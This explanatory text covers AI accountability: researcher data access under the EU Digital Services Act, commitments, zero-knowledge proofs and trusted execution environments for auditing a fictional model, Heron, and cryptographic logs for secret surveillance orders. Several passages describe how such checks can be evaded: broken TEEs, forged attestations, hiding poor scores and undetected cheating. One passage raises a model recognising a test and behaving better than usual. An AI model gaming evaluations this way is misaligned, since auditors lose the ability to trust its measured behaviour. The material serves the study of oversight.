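One legal remedy is a safe harbour, which protects researchers from punishment if they break a product's terms of use in good faith. Someone who tests whether a model refuses dangerous requests has to send some, and an ordinary user could lose an account or face a lawsuit for that. In 2022, the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring computer-crime charges over good-faith security research. Companies can still sue, however, and the policy may not cover research on other topics, such as bias. A safe harbour also wouldn't have given the researcher in the example any access beyond the public interface.

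The EU's Digital Services Act goes further, because it gives some researchers a right to access platform data. The Act covers online platforms of every size, but this right applies only to platforms and search engines that reach at least 10% of the EU's population, or about 45 million people. Researchers apply to the platform for data that is already public, under Article 40(12), while a national regulator decides on requests for non-public data, under Article 40(4).

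| | Developer's own programme | Safe harbour | Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The developer | A court or prosecutor, if there is a dispute | The regulator where the platform is based |
| What researchers gain | Whatever the developer offers | Protection, but no extra access | Non-public data about risks to the EU |
| Publication | As the agreement allows | Usually up to the researcher | Researchers must commit to publishing their results |

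Applicants under Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act must belong to a research organisation, be free of commercial interests and show that they can protect the data, though they needn't live in the EU. The research must concern "systemic risks", such as illegal content or harm to elections, health or children. A platform can object that a request would expose trade secrets, but the regulator has the final say. The maximum fine for breaking the Act is 6% of worldwide turnover (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

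The detailed rules for non-public data took effect in October 2025. Nearly eleven months later, regulators had not approved a single request, according to a conference talk by the social scientist Katrin Weller that Bruns (2026) summarises in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*. Most applications go to the Irish regulator because most of the big platforms have their European base in Ireland. Applicants go through several rounds of questions first. They also have to guess what data a platform holds, because platforms publish only superficial catalogues.

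The route for public data has produced more, but platforms disagree about what is public and are often slow to respond. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing this kind of research. The Act also does not define "data". In *Regulating a floating signifier*, Annabell (2026) argues that platforms exploit this by offering only ready-made sets of aggregated, anonymous figures.

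Article 40 became relevant to AI models in August 2026, when the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine because there was no category for chatbots. The article's term "data" probably does not include a model's weights or internal activity. Researchers have a better chance of getting records of use, which could settle questions that no access to the model can. If OpenAI said that ChatGPT rarely gives teenagers harmful advice about dieting, a researcher could count how often it had done so in a sample of real conversations, stripped of names. Access to the model would show only what ChatGPT might say to them.

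## Proving facts about a model without revealing it

An auditor, a judge or a visiting researcher has to look at secret evidence to check it. The owner must trust them not to leak it, and outsiders must trust them to report on it honestly. For some facts about a model, cryptography and special hardware can remove the need for anyone to look.

### Fingerprints, commitments and proofs

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string that serves as its fingerprint. Changing a single number in a model's weights changes the fingerprint completely. Nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same fingerprint, or to recover a file from its fingerprint.

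Suppose the maker of the fictional model Heron tests it on 600 dangerous requests and finds that it answers 12. The company wants to keep this figure private for now but show later that it hasn't changed it. It could publish the hash of "12", but there are only 601 possible results, so anyone could hash them all and find the match. The company therefore appends a long, secret random number to the figure before hashing. The published hash is called a commitment, because it hides the figure but binds the company to it. When the company later reveals the figure and the random number, anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with the published one.

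With a zero-knowledge proof, the company could show that the committed figure is below 30 without revealing it. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) lists the three properties such a proof needs: an honest prover can prove any true statement, a dishonest prover can't prove a false one, and the proof reveals nothing beyond the statement. But this proof would show only that the company committed to a number below 30. If an employee had typed 12 when the real count was 90, the proof would still be valid. To tie the number to the model, the company has to prove that the test produced it.

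One way to prove a fact about a model without revealing it is to run the test in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor that hides a computation from the machine's operator. The processor then issues an attestation, a report of the code and data it used, signed with a key that the operator can't extract. The other way is to prove every step of the calculation mathematically, which needs no special processor but takes far longer.

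### An audit inside a processor

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed an audit for a developer that won't reveal its model and an auditor that won't reveal its test. For Heron it would work like this:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test questions and the program that scores the answers.
2. A TEE starts from a published software image, creates an encryption key and signs a report on both. The developer and the auditor check the report, so they know the key belongs to a genuine TEE running the agreed software.
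3. The developer sends Heron's weights in encrypted form, and the auditor does the same with the questions and the scoring program. Only the TEE can decrypt them.
4. The TEE runs the test, produces a single overall score, and hashes the model and the test.
5. It signs an attestation that links those hashes to the score, publishes it in a public log, and shuts down.
6. When Heron goes into service, another TEE fetches the attestation, loads the model and hashes it. If the hash differs from that of the audited model, the TEE shuts down.
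7. A customer sends an encrypted question, and receives the answer with a new attestation linking the question, the answer, the model and its score.

The customer never sees the weights or the test questions, but can check the signature and the log. If Heron gives a harmful answer, the customer can give a regulator signed evidence that the audited model produced it. The system also catches honest mistakes, such as a company deploying the wrong version of its model.

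Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model that they compressed to 4 bits per weight so it would fit in the TEE. They ran 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks: MMLU, which tests general knowledge; XSum, which tests summarization; and ToxicChat, which tests whether a model produces toxic text.

| | Compressed model in the TEE | Compressed model on an ordinary processor | Uncompressed model on a graphics chip |
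|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to XSum's reference summaries | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

At these speeds, an answer of 400 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) takes more than three and a half minutes in the TEE and two seconds on the graphics chip. The TEE cost about 48 times as much. The paper's text says 21.7 times, but that figure matches the ordinary processor. Most of the extra cost came from not using a graphics chip, since the TEE itself only about doubled the price. Schnabl and colleagues expect that graphics chips with built-in TEEs could reduce the overhead to about five times. In 2025, however, such protection did not extend across several chips, and the largest models need more than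 one.

The design lets a developer get around the memory limit by having a TEE compress the model, auditing the compressed copy, and then selling access to the full version. This weakens the result, because the attestation proves that the copy came from the full model but not that the two behave alike. In the prototype, their scores on general knowledge differed by more than seven percentage points, although they also ran with different settings.

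### Trusting the chip maker

An attestation is only as trustworthy as the company behind the chip, which in the prototype was Amazon. An insider who stole the company's signing key, or a government that forced the company to use it, could produce a false report that outsiders could not tell from a true one. A hospital checking its software supplier can probably accept this risk, but a government checking a rival country's AI may be unable to, particularly if the chips come from that country.

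Researchers have also broken several kinds of TEE. Some attacks recover secrets from patterns in the encrypted memory, some interrupt the protected program at chosen moments, and some give the processor false information about where its data is. Because an attestation identifies a TEE's firmware and software, users can reject attestations from versions with known flaws, but this doesn't protect them against a flaw that only the attacker knows about. A developer that owns the machine would also have unlimited time to attack it unobserved.

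Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on trusted execution environments (TEEs) from several makers, so that each reader can rely on whichever maker they trust. This makes a false result less likely but a leak more likely, because every machine holds the weights and the questions, and a thief needs to break into only one.

### Proofs that need no special chip

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews the systems that prove mathematically that a model's calculations are correct. The developer commits to the weights, rewrites the calculation as arithmetic on whole numbers, and proves that every step is correct. Most of a model's work is multiplying large tables of numbers, where each entry in the result is a long sum. The verifier checks the sum without repeating it, by sending the developer random numbers in a series of short rounds, each of which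 halves the number of terms still in question. A sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds, and a false total has almost no chance of passing them all.

Checking a finished proof usually takes seconds, but making one is slow because the proof has to account for every intermediate value. For a model with 7 billion parameters, proving a single step of fine-tuning uses about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total. The work fits on one chip only because the program goes through the model layer by layer.

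Proving a model's output has become much faster. *DiFR* (2025) quotes an estimate based on zkLLM, an earlier system that took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. A model makes one pass for each new token, so proving a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days. Newer systems prove a whole answer at once. The fastest in the review by Xia and colleagues, from the company Attestable, proves 53 tokens per second for a model with 31 billion parameters, so an answer of the same length would take about 38 seconds.

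In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) handled a model with 70 billion parameters by proving only a sample of the calculation. Their result is the last row of this table, and the other rows come from Xia and colleagues. The systems ran on different hardware at different levels of precision, so the times are only roughly comparable.

| System | What it proves | Largest model (parameters) | Reported time or speed |
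|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | One pass over a text of 2,048 tokens | 13 billion | 803 seconds |
| DeepProve | A whole answer | 270 million | Up to 86 tokens per minute |
| Attestable | The model's output | 31 billion | 53 tokens per second |
| VeriLoRA | One step of fine-tuning | 13 billion | About 2 to 4 minutes |
| zkLLMPoT | A score on the auditor's text | 13 billion | 131 seconds for 512 tokens |
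| Seal, Then Sample | 5 of the 163 parts of a calculation | 70 billion | 1,259 seconds |

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the system closest to an audit. The auditor decides what to measure and which scores are acceptable, and the developer commits to the weights. The auditor reveals the test only after that, so the developer can't train the model on the questions or substitute a better model. The developer then runs the test and proves the score, and the auditor can check the proof in under half a second. At 131 seconds per passage, a test of 600 passages would take about 22 hours on one chip. That is practical for an audit, though the time covers only the model's main operations.

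The proof does not show how the developer trained the model or on what data, despite the words "proof of training" in the paper's full title. The score measures the probability the model assigns to a given text, such as a refusal, which is narrower than measuring what it would write in a long conversation. The developer also sees the questions, so the auditor needs new ones each time. A TEE can instead hide the model from the auditor and the test from the developer.

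*Seal, Then Sample* saves time by checking only a sample of the calculation, but it can easily miss cheating. The provider commits to the values passing between the parts of the calculation, then has to prove the first part, the last part and three others chosen at random. If exactly one of the other 161 parts is false, the sample has a 1.9% chance of including it. Catching the same cheat with 95% probability would take 160 audits. The random choice also has to come from outside, because if the provider's own commitments determined it, the provider could keep adjusting a fake until the sample missed it. On a small model, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. Lim and Yong do not claim that their proofs hide everything about the weights.

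Their proofs, like most in this field, also concern a version of the model converted to use whole numbers. In their tests, this version chose the same next token as the original about 85% of the time, so a valid proof about it is only approximate evidence about the original.

Some methods give up cryptographic certainty for speed. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model and 2.36 seconds to check the proof. Checking takes 12 milliseconds with the paper's own protocol, but the protocol relies on the assumption that different models' internal activity is easy enough to tell apart.

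A zero-knowledge proof is better than a trusted execution environment (TEE) when people who don't trust each other's chips need to check the same fact. It also suits small models, such as a formula that a benefits agency uses to choose claims for review, because proving facts about them should take far less computation than for a language model. A TEE is better when the model is large, customers want quick answers, or the test has to stay secret from the developer.

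Zero-knowledge proofs still require some trust. Many systems depend on secret random numbers created during set-up, and anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs. Lim and Yong generated theirs on their own computer, which is fine for measuring speed but not for a real service. Someone also has to check that the equations in the proof describe the intended model.

### Checking a cloud provider's work

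A business that pays to have a private model fine-tuned on its own data can't see whether the provider used all the data or skipped half the training. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a system called AFTune, which uses a trusted execution environment (TEE) only for spot checks.

The provider first publishes a hash of the model it starts from. It then trains on ordinary fast chips and divides the work into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model for a few steps of training. It saves the values at the edges of each block and sends their hashes to the customer. After training, the customer chooses some blocks, and a TEE on the provider's side recomputes them and compares the results. The provider can't know in advance which blocks the customer will choose, and the model never leaves the provider.

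Record-keeping slowed the training of Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, by 11% to 28%, depending on block size. The records took up 179 to 304 gigabytes per 2,048 training examples, and checking one block took 30 seconds to two minutes.

How well the checks work depends on the kind of cheating. In calculations for an 8-billion-parameter model, checking 5% of the blocks would catch a provider that skipped half the training steps 99% of the time. Checking 20% of the blocks at random would catch poisoning of a tenth of the training examples only 36% of the time, but a customer who suspected poisoning could check 10% of the blocks where data enters the model and catch it 98% of the time. Small changes to the weights are the hardest to find. If the provider altered a tenth of the weights in a single step, checking half the blocks would catch it only 50% to 75% of the time.

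AFTune can check a model's answers in the same way, but the TEE has to accept small mismatches because different chips round numbers slightly differently. With a common low-precision number format, the allowed mismatch was large enough to hide some deliberate manipulation, so Jin and colleagues recommend at least 32-bit precision for checking answers.

The customer still has to trust that the hash published at the start belongs to the model the provider advertises. Lim and Yong write that a commitment binds "particular weights, not a marketing name". An auditor or regulator who had seen the model would have to confirm that the hash matches the advertised model.

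### Government decisions under secret rules

Public bodies could use the same tools when publishing a rule would help people get round it. Kroll, Huey and colleagues argue in *Accountable Algorithms* (2016) that complete openness can be undesirable for systems that choose whom to audit for tax or search at an airport, because tax cheats and terrorists could exploit it. They propose designing such systems so that the agency can prove particular facts about them. A short summary, also called *Accountable Algorithms* (2016), recommends that policymakers think in terms of "invariants", facts about a system that hold whatever data it receives. One example might be that a fraud score never depends on nationality.

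An agency could commit to its rules before using them and attach a zero-knowledge proof to each decision. *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning*, the abstract of a Max Planck Institute for Informatics talk on this protocol, describes the result as a log whose integrity the public can verify. The Dutch state could have used such a log to support its claim that SyRI, its secret fraud-detection system, only compared data with fixed indicators. The judges could then have checked that claim, but they would still have had to decide whether the indicators were fair.

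Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replies to Kroll and colleagues that technical tools alone can't prevent discrimination, because its causes often lie outside the code. Suppose police stop members of one group more often than others. A program that counts previous stops will rate that group as riskier, even if the agency can prove it applied the same rules to everyone.

The rules themselves could also stay secret. In *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (2017), Goldwasser and Park propose a way for the public to verify that secret records comply with secret laws and that nobody has back-dated anything. This could be valuable if the laws later become public. Until then, outsiders would know that an agency had followed a rule that might permit almost anything.

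### Provable totals for secret surveillance orders

Frankle and colleagues, who include Goldwasser and Park, worked out a detailed system for the court orders that make American technology companies hand over users' data. Judges often seal these orders so that suspects don't find out, then forget to unseal them. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, had suggested attaching a public cover sheet with basic facts to each order. The cryptographic version would let the public check more while revealing less:

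- The judge posts a commitment to the order on a public ledger that nobody can edit, along with the date on which the seal expires.
- The police or other agency posts a commitment to its request for data, with a zero-knowledge proof that the request matches a judge's order.
- The company posts a commitment to the data it hands over, with a proof that it gave only what the order covered.

When the seal expires, anyone can ask for the order and check it against the commitment. If showing which order a request matches would reveal too much, the agency can prove only that the request matches one of 1,000 recent orders. In tests, making such a proof took at most a couple of minutes, and checking it took about a third of a second.

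The system can also produce national totals without any judge revealing an individual figure. Suppose a judge has approved seven orders and splits that number into three shares that add up to seven: 210, -350 and 147. No share reveals anything alone. The judge sends each share to a different appeals court. Every other judge does the same, each court adds up the shares it receives, and the courts' sums add up to the national total. The real design uses 12 appeals courts, and the individual figures stay secret unless all 12 are compromised. In a simulation with 1,000 judges, the courts' part of the calculation took less than 20 seconds. Counting how many judges had passed some threshold, such as ten orders for Google's data, could take tens of minutes.

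The 2018 MIT News article *Holding law enforcement accountable for electronic surveillance* described the system as a proof of concept and said the researchers were exploring a prototype with federal judges. Several agencies could calculate totals in the same way to publish how many AI models they had reviewed, without showing each other their lists.

Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that no technology can force people to record what really happened. They assume that judges post their orders honestly. If an agency sends a company a request that differs from the one on the ledger, the company can report it, and the agency can report a company that leaves something out. But if the two conspire and post nothing, no one can detect it from the ledger. The last safeguard is a trial, where the judge can ask for the records behind the evidence.

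The paper also suggests the system for the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which learned of the NSA's violations only when the government admitted them. That last safeguard would often be missing there, since much of the data may stay inside intelligence agencies permanently. Commitments also reveal that something exists, which is what a Glomar response hides. Frankle and colleagues suggest that judges could post as anonymous members of a large group. An intelligence agency might post the same number of commitments every month, using blank ones to make up the total.

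### What a valid proof leaves open

Suppose Heron's maker has a rule that the model must answer fewer than 30 of the 600 dangerous requests, and wants to convince outsiders that the model complies.

| Statement | Can a proof or an attestation show that it is true? |
|---|---|
| The model with this hash answered 12 of these 600 requests | Yes |
| The developer fixed the model before it saw the requests | Yes, if an independent record shows which came first |
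| The model that answered a customer is the one in the test | Yes, if each answer comes with an attestation or proof |
| The developer published every result | Only if it can't run a test without leaving a record |
| The 600 requests are a good test | No |
| A limit of 30 is strict enough | No |
| The developer uses no other model | No |

Proving a test's result does not make the test any better. If a lax auditor passed a model, a perfect proof of that pass would not make it stronger evidence. A proof of the score also cannot rule out that the model recognised the test and behaved better than usual. To judge the test itself, experts would have to examine the questions, which is harder when they are secret, and the public would have to be able to argue about the limit for passing.

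Developers could also hide bad results. The design by Schnabl and colleagues does not cover attacks that stop the system from working, so a developer that controlled the machine might be able to cut its connection before a poor score reached the public log. Requiring the auditor to register each test in the log before starting it would help, because an entry without a score would look suspicious.

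An attestation about one model does not rule out another, such as an unrestricted version that the company's engineers run on other machines. To rule that out, auditors would have to account for all of the company's computing power, as at the two highest assurance levels. Outsiders would then be relying partly on the auditors' count of the machines.
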